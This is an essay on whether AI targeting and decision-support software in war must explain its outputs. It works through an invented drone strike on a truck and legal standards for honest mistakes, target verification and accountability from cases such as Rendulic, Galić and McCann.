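# Explaining machine decisions that can kill: whether "it seemed right at the time" is enough

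## What is to be explained, to whom and when

Explainability, in computing, is the extent to which people can find out why a machine produced a particular output. It became a question of law and ethics as well as engineering when software began to take part in decisions that can kill, such as which vehicle to attack, which patient needs urgent care or when a car should brake. Much of that software works in ways nobody can fully follow. When it errs and someone dies, the people who relied on it, those who must judge them and the relatives of the dead all want to know why. Lawyers, engineers and soldiers disagree about what would count as an answer and whether one produced afterwards can ever be good enough.

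In an invented case, a drone films a road in a war zone. Software draws a box around a truck on the operator's screen and labels it "rocket carrier, score 0.90". The operator has sixty seconds before the truck reaches a town. She approves the strike, which kills the driver. Soldiers later find steel pipes in the wreck.

### Three answers to "why?"

The shortest answer is that the score was high. This is the machine's form of "it seemed right at the time", and it is true but incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the software reached the score or how far the score can be trusted. The 0.90 is the result of a long calculation and reflects how closely the image matches pictures that people had labelled "rocket carrier" when they built the software. Deakin University's *Please explain the need for explainable AI* (2018) describes a test in which Amazon's commercial image-recognition service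 was given a photograph of a cat on a couch and returned "slide" as one of its two top labels, at 97.1%.

The reliability of even a well-calibrated score depends on where people use it. Suppose that half the trucks in tests were rocket carriers, and that nine in ten of the trucks scoring 0.90 were carriers. A score of 0.90 then multiplies the odds by nine. On a road where only one truck in a hundred is a carrier, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the score raises them to 9 to 99. About one in twelve trucks scoring 0.90 on that road is a carrier, although the operator sees the same label as in the tests.

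A fuller answer identifies the features of the image that produced the score. Engineers call this feature attribution. It gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output, often shown as a heat map over the picture. Here the map might highlight the long cylinders on the truck's bed but not the cab, which suggests that the software reacted to the load and not, for example, to the shadow of a tree. But pipes are long cylinders too, and the map doesn't show whether the software could distinguish pipes from other long cylinders. The map is also a post-hoc explanation, meaning one generated or written separately after the decision. Such an explanation may be faithful, identifying what actually produced the decision, or it may only sound plausible.

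Heat maps cover less than people tend to assume. Winikoff (2024) points out that explanation techniques typically deal with individual components, often machine-learning ones, rather than whole systems. The strike on the truck also depended on the camera, whoever chose that road to watch, the threshold above which a label appears, and the sixty seconds, none of which even a perfect account of the classifier would cover.

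The third answer is a decision record, stored at the time of the decision, which covers the inputs, the software version, the outputs, what the operator saw and did, and when. From it an investigator might learn that dust blurred half the frames, that the software had ranked "flatbed lorry" second, that a report of a pipe depot nearby was in the database but never appeared on the screen, and that the operator enlarged the image for four seconds. The record can also include rejected alternatives, if a person or some part of the software considered any. A network that turns pixels into labels may not consider alternatives, in which case the record shows what went in and what came out but doesn't explain the step between. Even with a complete record, a person has to judge whether four seconds was long enough.

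### Why nobody can read the reason off the network

Older software follows rules that a programmer wrote, for instance that a vehicle with a launch rail and at least four axles counts as a rocket carrier. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) contrasts such rule-based tools with machine-learning tools in its observations on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, an ICRC report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel. Rule-based tools always give the same output for the same input, which makes them easier to predict and explain but less useful where nobody can write down the relevant variables. Machine-learning tools build their own rules from examples and work with probabilities. However, many trained classifiers also return the same score for the same image every time, so the more important difference is that no person wrote their rules.

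A neural network, the usual kind of image classifier, starts from the brightness of each pixel. It multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function such as turning negative sums into zero, and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same. During training, a program compares the final output with the label a person gave the picture and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds the network classifies well. It may contain millions of weights, and usually no single one stands for "launch rail". The model is called opaque because someone with full access can print every weight and check every multiplication without finding anything a person could assess as a reason. An inherently interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a points table, is simple enough that its own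 working serves as the explanation.

The software's opacity matters more because its scores often do not fall when the input is unfamiliar. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that operators cannot reliably catch these failures as they happen. If the training pictures included few lorries carrying pipes, training did little to teach the software to distinguish pipes from rockets, and an operator cannot tell this from a score of 0.90.

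### Weapons that select and software that recommends

The software in the truck case is a decision-support system, which recommends a decision that a person then approves or rejects. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, though a person may still be watching. The US Department of Defense's definition, which Heller (2023) quotes, includes weapons that an operator can override, as long as the weapon can select and engage targets without further input. An autonomous weapon doesn't need artificial intelligence, and some writers include landmines in the category.

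Lawfare, a US publication on security law, gives examples of weapons with different degrees of autonomy. A homing munition follows a target that a person chose before launch. A missile-defence system identifies and engages incoming threats, but an operator can intervene. A loitering munition searches an area for a long period and attacks what it selects. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz describes a loitering munition that flies to an area and runs an image classifier on successive pictures until it finds a Russian tank, which it then destroys.

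That classifier could be the one on the operator's screen, but the route from error to death would differ. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes the route as direct for autonomous weapons and indirect for decision support, where a false identification causes harm only if a person acts on it. The paper also places autonomous weapons in the execution of a mission, whereas decision support can be used earlier in the targeting cycle, when staff set objectives and draw up target lists. A mistake about the truck may therefore be days old by the time the operator sees the label.

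The difference also affects who can receive an explanation. An autonomous weapon does not wait for anyone's approval. If an operator is supervising it, an explanation can still reach her in time for her to override the attack, though with missile defence she may have only seconds. If nobody supervises the weapon after launch, any explanation has to reach the commander beforehand, and it can only concern trucks in general, not a particular truck. In practice the distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a human who relies too much on the software can become a "passive approver". One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without looking for contrary information or alternatives. Speed and volume also make passive approval more likely. According to investigative reporting cited in cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica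 of AI*, Israel's Habsora system recommended sites to bomb in Gaza in real time, in numbers that human analysts could not have matched.

### Who asks, and when

The operator, who supervises the machine and can approve, reject or stop its action, asks for an explanation before the act. Her only source may be the screen; UNIDIR (2022), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, calls the human–machine interface the physical link between operators and an autonomous weapon. The ICRC wants users of decision-support systems to have the time and ability to understand outputs, challenge them and check them against another source. But the trend is towards less time, and Holland Michel reports estimates that work that once took minutes could take seconds. An operator with sixty seconds cannot study a causal account of a neural network, but she can use information that might change her mind,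 such as the unprocessed image, a second sensor's view, or a warning that nobody has tested the classifier on this type of road.

The commander, who authorises the use of the weapon or the attack and answers for it in law, asks for an explanation afterwards, as does an investigator. Both have more time and a different concern, which is whether it will happen again that night. To find out, they need the decision record and a preserved copy of the same software version, so that they can rerun the original images, alter them and see when the label changes. They also need to know what the people involved had permitted. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on US policy for lethal autonomous weapons, builds his framework on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, with operators answerable for the missions they authorise. Applying that framework to the truck case requires a record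 of the limits in force that day.

A court or the driver's family may ask for an explanation years after the strike. They want to know who decided what, on what grounds, and who owes the family a remedy. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons obscure this because the decision is spread across the machine, its developers and its operators, so no single actor is definitively responsible. That conclusion seems too strong for the truck, where an identifiable person approved the strike, but the family still faces several parties who can each blame another. The family also has to rely on evidence held by the people they accuse. A heat map that the manufacturer computes for the trial is weaker evidence than a log that nobody could alter after the strike.

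When these people ask for an explanation, they often want different things. Explaining a decision means giving its causes. Predicting one means saying beforehand how the machine will behave, with this truck or over a thousand of them. Justifying one means showing that it was the right decision, given what people knew or could have found out. Engineers might establish in trials that the classifier mistakes pipes for rockets in one case out of fifty, without knowing why. They could then predict how often it will make this mistake but not explain it. An investigator might prove that the score was due to the cylinders, which would explain the label but not justify the strike. If a second drone and an observer on the ground had both reported a launcher, the operator's approval might have been justified even though the truck carried pipes and she knew nothing about the network.

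In war, justification depends in part on precautions in attack, the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target and spare civilians. Blame depends heavily on what people could have predicted. Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* applies to autonomous weapons the idea of foreseeability, which courts use in injury cases when deciding whether it is fair to hold a defendant responsible. Explanation matters to blame too, because opaque models make outcomes harder to foresee. The Asser Institute's *New publication performance or explainability a law of war perspective* summarises an argument by the legal scholars Kwik and van Engers that it is difficult to hold people to account for outcomes they could not reasonably have foreseen.

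### The same demand in medicine, driving and engineering

The computer scientist Tim Miller (2019) imagines a medical specialist who recommends surgery and, when the patient asks why, replies that "it just feels right". He suggests that most patients would get a second opinion, yet automated tools may put them in the same position. A stated reason can also mislead. In Communications of the ACM, Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard gives the example of software that analyses medical records, in which race seems to be an important indicator when in fact patients of different races go to hospitals that use different procedures. A doctor who read "race" in a list of influential features would misunderstand the cause of the pattern, even though the list was accurate.

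Passengers as well as crash investigators want self-driving cars to explain their decisions. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, by Langley, Meadows and colleagues, starts with a passenger whose self-driving car takes an unfamiliar turn. After a crash, people expect a black box to provide the data and the analysis behind the car's action. Technology and Society's *Why Did the AI Cross The Road* (2018) argues that this expectation is hopeless, partly because research suggests that people themselves make decisions before they are aware of making them. That is some reason to doubt any rationale composed after the event, but much less reason to doubt recorded speed, braking and sensor readings, which do not depend on anyone's insight into their own motives.

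One early call for explainability is *Ethically Aligned Design*, a draft that the IEEE, the professional body of electrical and electronics engineers, published for public comment in December 2016. Its chapter on autonomous weapons says automated decisions should be explainable "both in the moment and after the fact". It recommends audit logs, a reliable record of which user gave which authorisation, and tamper-proof storage of the authorisation signals. It also calls for interfaces through which the user can question the system's goals, reasons and constraints, "such that the user could be held culpable", so an operator who could have questioned the system but did not could no longer use ignorance as an excuse.

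The draft also raised the question of how long clearance lasts once a weapon has requested permission to fire and the operator has granted it. A delay of less than a second would probably be acceptable, but over several minutes the situation may change. It is also often unclear whether clearance covers one shot or an indefinite pursuit. In the truck case, a record of the word "approved" is therefore of little use without the time, the image on the screen at that time, and the limits of what the operator approved.

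None of this was binding. The IEEE released a second version in December 2017, according to its *EADv2 Feedback*, and the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics lab later described the weapons part of the IEEE's ethics code as still under development. The IEEE's standards arm has since published *A Framework for Human Decision-Making*, a white paper that traces human responsibility across the whole life of a military system, including well before and after the operator's sixty seconds.

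There are three competing views on what to require. The first is that armed forces may lawfully use such a machine only if people can obtain the reasons for its decisions. The second is that a low error rate in realistic tests protects the truck driver better than any account of reasons, and that regulators should ask for a low error rate first. The third is that designers must build the reasons into the system and have it store them as it makes each decision, because nobody can be trusted to reconstruct them after a death.

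## What the law accepts from someone who says it seemed right

Courts were judging lethal mistakes long before software was involved, and they seldom treat a mistake as a crime in itself. What they require beyond sincerity depends on the rule they are applying and on who has to answer for the death. Courts have sometimes excused the person who fired but still held the authorities behind that person responsible.

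### Honest mistakes

In the autumn of 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic retreated through Finnmark, in the far north of Norway. He expected Soviet troops to pursue him, so he removed the population and had his soldiers burn the houses and destroy anything the troops could use, but the pursuit never came. A US tribunal at Nuremberg tried him in the Hostages case, and in 1948 it acquitted him on this charge but convicted him on others. The judges conceded that in hindsight one could well find no military necessity for the destruction, but held that they had to judge the situation as it appeared to Rendulic at the time. This principle is now called the Rendulic rule.

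The Rendulic rule protects a commander from being judged in hindsight, but a court can still question how he used what he knew. The tribunal considered how little Rendulic could find out about Soviet intentions. It excused his error because the facts before him could justify his decision once he had considered "all the factors and existing possibilities". Under this rule, the discovery of the steel pipes in the wreck does not by itself make the operator who approved the strike on the truck guilty. A court would ask what her screen showed and what else she could have checked in sixty seconds.

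The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) put more weight on whether the belief was reasonable. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, for a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected after making reasonable use of the available information. Where the victim's status was in dispute, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person in those circumstances could not have believed the victim was a combatant. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) cites a similar test from the 2019 appeal judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serb leader, in which the judges asked whether the attacker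 could reasonably have believed, on the information available, that the object was contributing to military action.

The person imagined by the legal test is well informed, so a commander can't strengthen a defence by leaving reports unread. If the pipe-depot report never reached the operator's screen, she can hardly have used it unreasonably, but whoever decided what the screen would show has a weaker defence.

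The International Criminal Court (ICC) requires less: Article 32 of its Statute excuses a mistake of fact only if it negates the mental element of the crime. For most crimes that element is intent and knowledge, and an operator who sincerely mistakes a lorry for a rocket carrier neither intends to attack civilians nor knows that she is doing so. Coco (2023) explains in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* that the mistake therefore doesn't have to be reasonable. It must be honest, however, and judges may treat a wildly unreasonable mistake as a sign that the accused invented it afterwards.

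Outside war, the European Court of Human Rights looks for good reasons as well as honesty. In March 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish republican armed group, who they believed were about to detonate a car bomb by remote control. The three had no weapons or detonator, and their car in Gibraltar held no bomb, although police later found explosives in another car in Spain. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995) the Court did not fault the soldiers. It said that a state's agents may use force on an honest belief "perceived, for good reasons, to be valid at the time", even if the belief turns out to be mistaken. But it found, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life in how it controlled the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar, had not allowed enough for errors in their intelligence,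 and had given the soldiers working hypotheses as if they were certainties. A box labelled "rocket carrier" can also make a hypothesis look certain to an operator who has never learnt how often a score of 0.90 is correct on that road.

In July 2005 London police shot Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician, on an Underground train after mistaking him for one of the men behind failed bombings the day before. Prosecutors charged no individual officer, but in 2007 a jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner of breaking health and safety law in its handling of the operation. De Menezes's cousin took the case to the European Court of Human Rights as *Armani da Silva v. the United Kingdom*. The English law of self-defence asks whether the officer honestly believed that force was necessary, and treats the unreasonableness of a belief only as evidence that he did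 not honestly hold it. In 2016 the Court accepted this test by thirteen votes to four. It said it would itself ask whether the belief was "subjectively reasonable", meaning that the officer had reasons that were good from his position, and that it would struggle to accept a belief without such reasons as honest.

In both cases the people who fired fared better than the organisation that had told them what they were looking at. It is disputed how far these human rights tests apply in battle, but a police force that used similar software would certainly be subject to them.

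### Duties before an attack

Criminal trials take place after an attack, but the law of war also regulates what attackers must do beforehand. Distinction requires them to direct force only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, which include verifying targets. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to confirm that the target is a military objective. States outside the treaty have the same duty under customary law.

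Sari divides verification into four tasks. In the truck case, someone has to gather information about the vehicle, judge how reliable that information is, decide whether such a vehicle counts in law as a military objective, and confirm that this particular truck is the vehicle in question. An attacker who has established that rocket launchers are military objectives as a class still has to determine whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The duty also lasts until the attack begins, so a truck's place on an approved target list does not discharge it.

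The operator cannot leave all this to her superiors. Sari finds that state practice now rejects limiting responsibility for verifying targets to high commands, although some governments argued in the 1970s that only high commands could realistically do it. The British military manual, for example, extends responsibility to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether they have any discretion over the attack.

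Attackers do not have to guarantee that they have identified a military objective. The diplomats who negotiated the Protocol rejected a draft that would have obliged attackers to *ensure* this, and required only what is feasible. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, which include the danger to the attackers' own troops and the other demands on scarce surveillance aircraft. An operator with one drone and a minute to decide therefore has to do less checking than a headquarters with a week.

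But a party to a conflict may have caused its own shortage of time. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a military that chooses a faster, AI-enabled method of attack cannot use the lost time to excuse skipping precautions. The town ahead of the truck creates a real deadline, because an explosion there could kill many more people. But if the software had been following the truck for twenty minutes and passed it to the operator only at the end because she was working through thirty other alerts, most of the pressure came from how her own side had organised the work.

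States also disagree about how sure an attacker must be. In Sari's survey, Norway requires that the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain speak of reasonable certainty, and the United Kingdom gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial. The United States asks for an honest belief in good faith and rules out mere speculation. Under the ICRC's official commentary, even slight doubt obliges the attacker to seek more information, a standard that many lawyers reject as unworkable in war. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm that misidentifying the target would do.

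In the truck case, rocket carriers are rare on the road, so a score of 0.90 left the odds that the truck was a carrier at only 1 to 11, far below Norway's standard. To make the odds even, the attacker would need a second, independent source that is 11 times as likely to report a carrier when there is one as when there isn't. If reasonable certainty meant 19 chances in 20, a figure chosen only for illustration, the second source would have to be 209 times as likely.

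Proportionality depends on verification, because an attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only if there is a military objective. Destroying a truck carrying rockets brings an advantage that might outweigh some harm to bystanders, but destroying one carrying pipes brings none. If the truck is civilian, the rule forbids attacking it, however few people would die.

### The case for requiring reasons

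Suppose a soldier, rather than the software, had reported the rocket carrier. The commander could ask what he saw. If he answered "long tubes", the commander might wonder whether they were pipes. If he answered "a launch rail and stabilising legs", the commander would have much better grounds for a strike. The software can give a score of 0.90 in either case. Attackers must judge how reliable their information is before they act on it, and a score alone gives them very little to judge it by.

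A court might not accept "it seemed right" either. Sari describes the ICTY trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges rejected a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. The same objection applies to "the computer identified it" if nobody can say on what basis. So where the law excuses a mistake only if its grounds were reasonable, people who cannot state the grounds for the machine's decision seem unable to show that their mistake should be excused.

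Scott Sullivan, a professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, applies this reasoning to each targeting duty in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024). He accepts that AI may be better than people at distinguishing ordinary military targets from civilians, but he is less confident about its use on civilians who may be taking a direct part in the fighting. Direct participation has no agreed definition, and under a US naval handbook combatants must make an honest determination from all the relevant facts. A commander who doesn't know which facts the software used can hardly do that. Proportionality is harder still, because it compares two different kinds of thing and the value of a strike changes with the course of the war. If a model has done the weighing, the commander may have lost control of the assessment without noticing. On precautions, Sullivan argues that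 a target is difficult to verify without knowing what information made it a target and how the system weighed it.

His argument is most persuasive where the software produces something close to a legal conclusion, such as "this person is a fighter" or "the expected harm is acceptable". It is weaker where the software labels a truck a "rocket carrier", because that is a claim about a physical object, which an operator can check against the picture without knowing how the software reached it.

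Hughes, who wrote on target recognition as a doctoral candidate in law at Lancaster University, explains why a good track record may not be reassuring. Deep learning, the method behind most image classifiers, produces algorithms that do not understand context and that people find almost impossible to follow, so they can appear to work as intended when they do not. For example, a classifier might have learnt to recognise the kind of road rocket carriers usually use. It would be right for months, then misidentify the first lorry to take the same road. Hughes concludes that these algorithms could comply with targeting rules in some very narrow circumstances, but that they make it harder for operators, commanders and weapons reviewers to fulfil their legal duties. He would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons unless developers can make them explainable and able to understand the context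 of a targeting decision.

Kwik and Van Engers, two legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, give the fullest version of the argument in *Algorithmic fog of war* (2021). They follow an opaque weapon from the laboratory to the investigation after a strike, and find that the law requires something different at each stage.

During development, the state has to establish that the weapon is not indiscriminate: its users must be able to direct it at a specific military objective and control its effects. The ICTY regarded the Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because its users could not direct it at specific targets in Zagreb. States that have joined the Protocol must also review new weapons under its Article 36. Reviewers can measure how often a classifier errs on test images, but they cannot list every situation in which it will be used. Kwik and Van Engers compare explanations at this stage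 to an exam in which students have to show their reasoning, because an examiner cannot otherwise tell whether they have learnt the subject or misunderstood it. If reviewers find a weakness, they can approve the weapon on condition that nobody uses it where the weakness matters.

Kwik and Van Engers ask for much less at deployment. Few commanders could trace an algorithm's working, and none could reasonably do so while lives are at stake. A commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the specific situation, including how the enemy might try to fool it. Knowing how changes in the input affect the output would probably be enough. That knowledge has to come from the earlier tests. Kwik and Van Engers cite the US Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its designers had paid too little attention to finding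 its weaknesses, so its operators never learnt about them.

After a suspected violation, the state has to find out what happened, prevent it from happening again, and prosecute the gravest breaches. This is when people most need to know why the machine did what it did. If the same software runs in a hundred drones, the state has to correct it in all of them. An opaque model makes it harder to tell whether the cause was the user, the weather, the enemy or some combination that nobody could have foreseen.

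Kwik and Van Engers conclude that a state arguably cannot lawfully use *fully* opaque systems. But they acknowledge that no rule expressly forbids opaque AI, that opacity is a matter of degree, and that the law does not penalise people who act in good faith on reasonable expectations that turn out to be wrong. They also leave aside software that only supports tactical decisions, which is what the operator in the truck case was using. The commander has the same duties with either kind of system, but it is less clear that such software needs a weapons review.

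Human Rights Watch reaches a similar conclusion about this kind of decision-support software. In its briefing for United Nations discussions in June 2026, it says people may be unable to see into a system because of its mathematics, missing data records, trade secrets, classification, poor training or lack of time. It argues that users who cannot see that an inference is unreliable cannot meet their obligations. It wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI system until they have safeguards in place, including an explainability requirement. Several of these obstacles have nothing to do with neural networks, and an army could remove them by training its operators and telling them what the software has and hasn't been tested on.

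### The operator, the commander and the state

If an investigator asked the operator to account for the strike, she would have to show whether she used her sixty seconds to look at the unprocessed image and ask for a second view, and whether she followed the instructions on when to trust the label. If she could see that dust blurred the picture, that would count against her. She would not have to explain the network, which no operator could do, let alone in a minute.

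The commander would have to explain why this software was in use on this road. According to Sari, the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor concluded that a commander must set up an effective intelligence-gathering system and direct the forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly. Here the commander would need to know how the classifier had performed on similar vehicles and roughly how many rocket carriers to expect on the road, and to make sure that the pipe depot appeared on the screen. The state would have to show that it had tested the software for this use, trained the people who relied on it, investigated the death and acted on what it found. As the Gibraltar case illustrates, a state can be responsible even when no individual did anything wrong.

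A criminal conviction of the operator is much less likely, and her deference to the machine makes it even less likely. The ICC's crime of attacking civilians requires that she knew the people she attacked were civilians and meant to attack them. Coco expects an operator who trusted a wrong label would usually lack that knowledge. The scholar Tim McFarland has proposed counting "wilful blindness" as knowledge, which would cover someone who realised the target was very probably civilian and deliberately avoided finding out. No ICC decision has endorsed this, and even a wilfully blind operator might lack the intent to attack civilians.

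For the separate crime of causing excessive civilian harm, the ICC's rules require the accused to have actually judged that the harm would be excessive. This has the strange result that an operator who left the weighing to the software probably cannot be guilty, while one who weighed the harm, saw that it was excessive and went ahead can be.

Other courts have used broader standards. The ICTY accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, meaning that the accused foresaw that civilians might be hit and accepted that risk. That could cover an operator who suspected that the software confused pipes with rockets and approved the strike anyway. It would not cover one who had no reason to doubt the label, and Coco points out that automation bias may prevent her from noticing the risk. Only a negligence standard would clearly cover her. Under English law, she would be negligent if she fell below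 the standard of a reasonable person in the circumstances, while the US Model Penal Code requires a "gross deviation" from that standard. Coco suggests that national lawmakers consider adding negligence, or even liability without fault, to their war crimes legislation, with lower sentences than for deliberate crimes.

Convicting the commander for the operator's actions is difficult for the same reason. Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, so it ordinarily requires that a subordinate has committed one. If the operator lacked the necessary state of mind, there may be no such crime. Some scholars would extend the doctrine to acts of the weapon itself, but Coco finds no support for this in court decisions.

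Under these rules, people are legally safer if they don't know about a weapon's faults. If a weapons review finds that the classifier mistakes pipes for rockets and every operator is warned, an operator who ignores the warning may be reckless, but she is innocent if nobody looked for the weakness. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity can shield users and designers in this way. They cite *United States v. Coscia*, in which a trader was convicted of placing false orders by algorithm. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked programmers to build the software for that purpose. If he had told the software only to maximise profit and it had learned to place false orders by itself, the prosecution would have struggled to prove intent.

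### Whether there is an accountability gap

A soldier who fires at a vehicle in the sincere but mistaken belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller, an international lawyer whose 2023 article argues in favour of using autonomous weapons, uses these cases to answer the objection that such weapons create an accountability gap because an operator can kill the wrong person without committing a crime. He argues that autonomous weapons would make matters worse only if they left more deaths without anyone to blame than human soldiers do. He expects them to leave fewer, because he thinks they will identify targets more accurately.

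In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo replies that the comparison is unsound and that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable. Armies mostly combine people and machines, so human and machine errors are hard to separate. For example, an analyst's assumption about how fighters behave becomes part of a target profile, and the software's suggestion then shapes what another analyst sees. Armies also lack good statistics on how often people misidentify targets, so the claim that machines do better has no clear benchmark.

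Bo also doubts that "mistake" is always the right word. She quotes the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how everyone involved in an air strike can feel blameless. The targeting officer thinks the commander forced an unrealistic casualty estimate, the commander relied on what looked like good information, and both can blame the intelligence. When software is involved, they can blame that too. Bo also sees the opposite danger, that one person is blamed for too much. After some aircraft accidents, investigators and courts still blamed the pilot even though automated systems had taken over much of the control. The operator in the truck case could likewise be blamed, as the nearest person, for decisions that other people made months earlier.

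Heller seems right about the operator considered alone. Mistaking pipes for rockets on a screen is no more criminal than doing so through binoculars. His comparison is less convincing for the developers and commanders behind her. A soldier's poor eyesight affects only that soldier's shots, while a flaw in a classifier affects every system that uses it, and somebody had the chance to find it first. Bo expects the law to move towards liability based on risk and on failures of supervision, which would depend on how far people could foresee and understand the system's dangers. Explanations would then matter a good deal, mostly as evidence of what developers and commanders knew before the strike, but they would do little to change an honest operator's position.

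### Reasons, or good grounds for relying on the machine

Article 57 requires an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target, but not to know why a sensor, an informant or a computer reported what it did. Sari also argues that nothing in the article reserves verification to human beings. The ICRC takes the opposite view in a 2026 position paper. It accepts that machines may perform technical tasks but insists that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that with an autonomous weapon they must do so when they activate it. Sari objects that at activation there is no particular target to assess, since the weapon has yet to find one. If only people may make the legal assessment, and they cannot make it at activation, every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states accept.

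That is a strong objection to the ICRC's reasoning, but it doesn't settle what people need to know before they delegate. A commander who is allowed to let a machine match objects to a profile may still need good grounds for believing it matches them well. The question is whether only the machine's reasons can supply those grounds.

Domestic law suggests that explanations of a machine's inner workings are not always necessary. Sullivan compares commanders to police officers, who have to state the evidence that justifies an arrest. Yet in *Florida v. Harris* (2013) the US Supreme Court upheld a police search of a truck based on a trained dog's reaction. The judges held that records of the dog's training and testing could be enough, as long as the defendant had a chance to challenge them. No one expected the officer to know which molecules the dog had smelt. Calculating the odds that a truck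 is a rocket carrier is similar. The calculation uses the classifier's error rates and the number of rocket carriers on the road, and does not require knowing how the network works inside. Whether testing is enough in war is a separate dispute.

States have not treated explainability as an established legal duty either. The 2023 US-led political declaration on military AI doesn't mention it, which Sullivan himself regrets, and calls only for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. The June 2026 draft text from the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement and control but, according to Sari, does not specify which parts of verification a machine may perform. The ICRC has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States might adopt this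 ban, but it is not yet law.

Even so, an attacker sometimes cannot have good grounds without knowing a good deal about what the machine's output is based on. One such case is when the machine recognises a stand-in for the legally relevant feature. Sari contrasts two Israeli weapons. The Harpy searches for emissions from hostile air-defence radars, and those emissions are what make the radar a target. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb whose software learns what a type of target looks like. If such a weapon searched an area for its own targets, its reliability would depend on how well the learnt features match the legal category. In the case of the truck, the legally relevant fact is that it carries rockets, but the software may have learnt only to recognise long cylinders. Bo gives a more troubling example from reports on targeting software, which can mark people as combatants if they regularly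 change their phone number and meet other indicators. A commander who doesn't know that the software relies on phone numbers cannot tell whether its output has anything to do with taking part in hostilities.

Another problem arises when the attacker combines the machine's output with other evidence. Suppose the operator has a score of 0.90 and an informant's report of a rocket carrier on that road. If the software used only the image, the report is new evidence and raises the odds that the identification is correct. If the software had already used the report to calculate the score, she would be counting it twice. To avoid this, she has to know what went into the score, but not how the network weighed it. Much of what Sullivan asks for is information of this kind, which a list of inputs on the screen would supply.

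How much a missing explanation matters also depends on who has to prove what. In a criminal trial the prosecution carries the burden of proof, so the accused usually benefits when nobody can reconstruct the machine's grounds. The argument that people who cannot state the grounds cannot show that those grounds were reasonable is therefore weak against an operator on trial. It is stronger before an attack, when a commander has to decide whether the available information is good enough, and against a state that has to account for a death.

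The demand for reasons is hardest to avoid in the investigation, because a tested error rate doesn't show what went wrong in the case of one truck. But even there the duty is to prevent a repetition, and Kwik and Van Engers accept that users who cannot correct a fault may withdraw the weapon instead. A state that never learns why its software mistook pipes for rockets could stop using it, or at least keep it away from roads where trucks carry pipes.

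## The case that tested performance matters more than reasons

Supporters of the second view would judge targeting software by how often it gets the wrong person killed, and would ask for reasons only where they reduce that number. Engineers can measure an error rate before anyone is in danger, whereas an explanation of the strike on the truck comes too late to help the driver. Kwik and Van Engers report a common argument for automated weapons, that software faster and more accurate than soldiers will harm fewer civilians. Some add that many human violations come from emotion, irrationality and bias, which software would avoid. If they are right, a rule that bars accurate software because nobody can explain it will lead to more deaths.

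### Knowing a machine without understanding it

In a 2024 critique of explainable AI in the military, the philosopher Nathan Wood put more weight on how well people and machines work together. Wood and Rebera (2026) develop this idea in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, where they compare a skilled operator to an animal handler. A good handler cannot explain how a dog's brain works but notices small cues that show what the dog is doing, what it will probably do next and when something is wrong. Similarly, the operator in the truck case might learn that the software's scores fluctuate in dust, or that the software does badly with lorries seen from behind. The judges in *Florida v. Harris* relied on records of the dog's training and testing, and Wood would add the handler's experience of the individual animal.

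Wood and Rebera think explanations can help an operator get to know a system but can never be enough. People also notice things that nobody thought to program. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss that he is bathing, and many soldiers would hesitate to shoot a bathing man even if the law allowed it.

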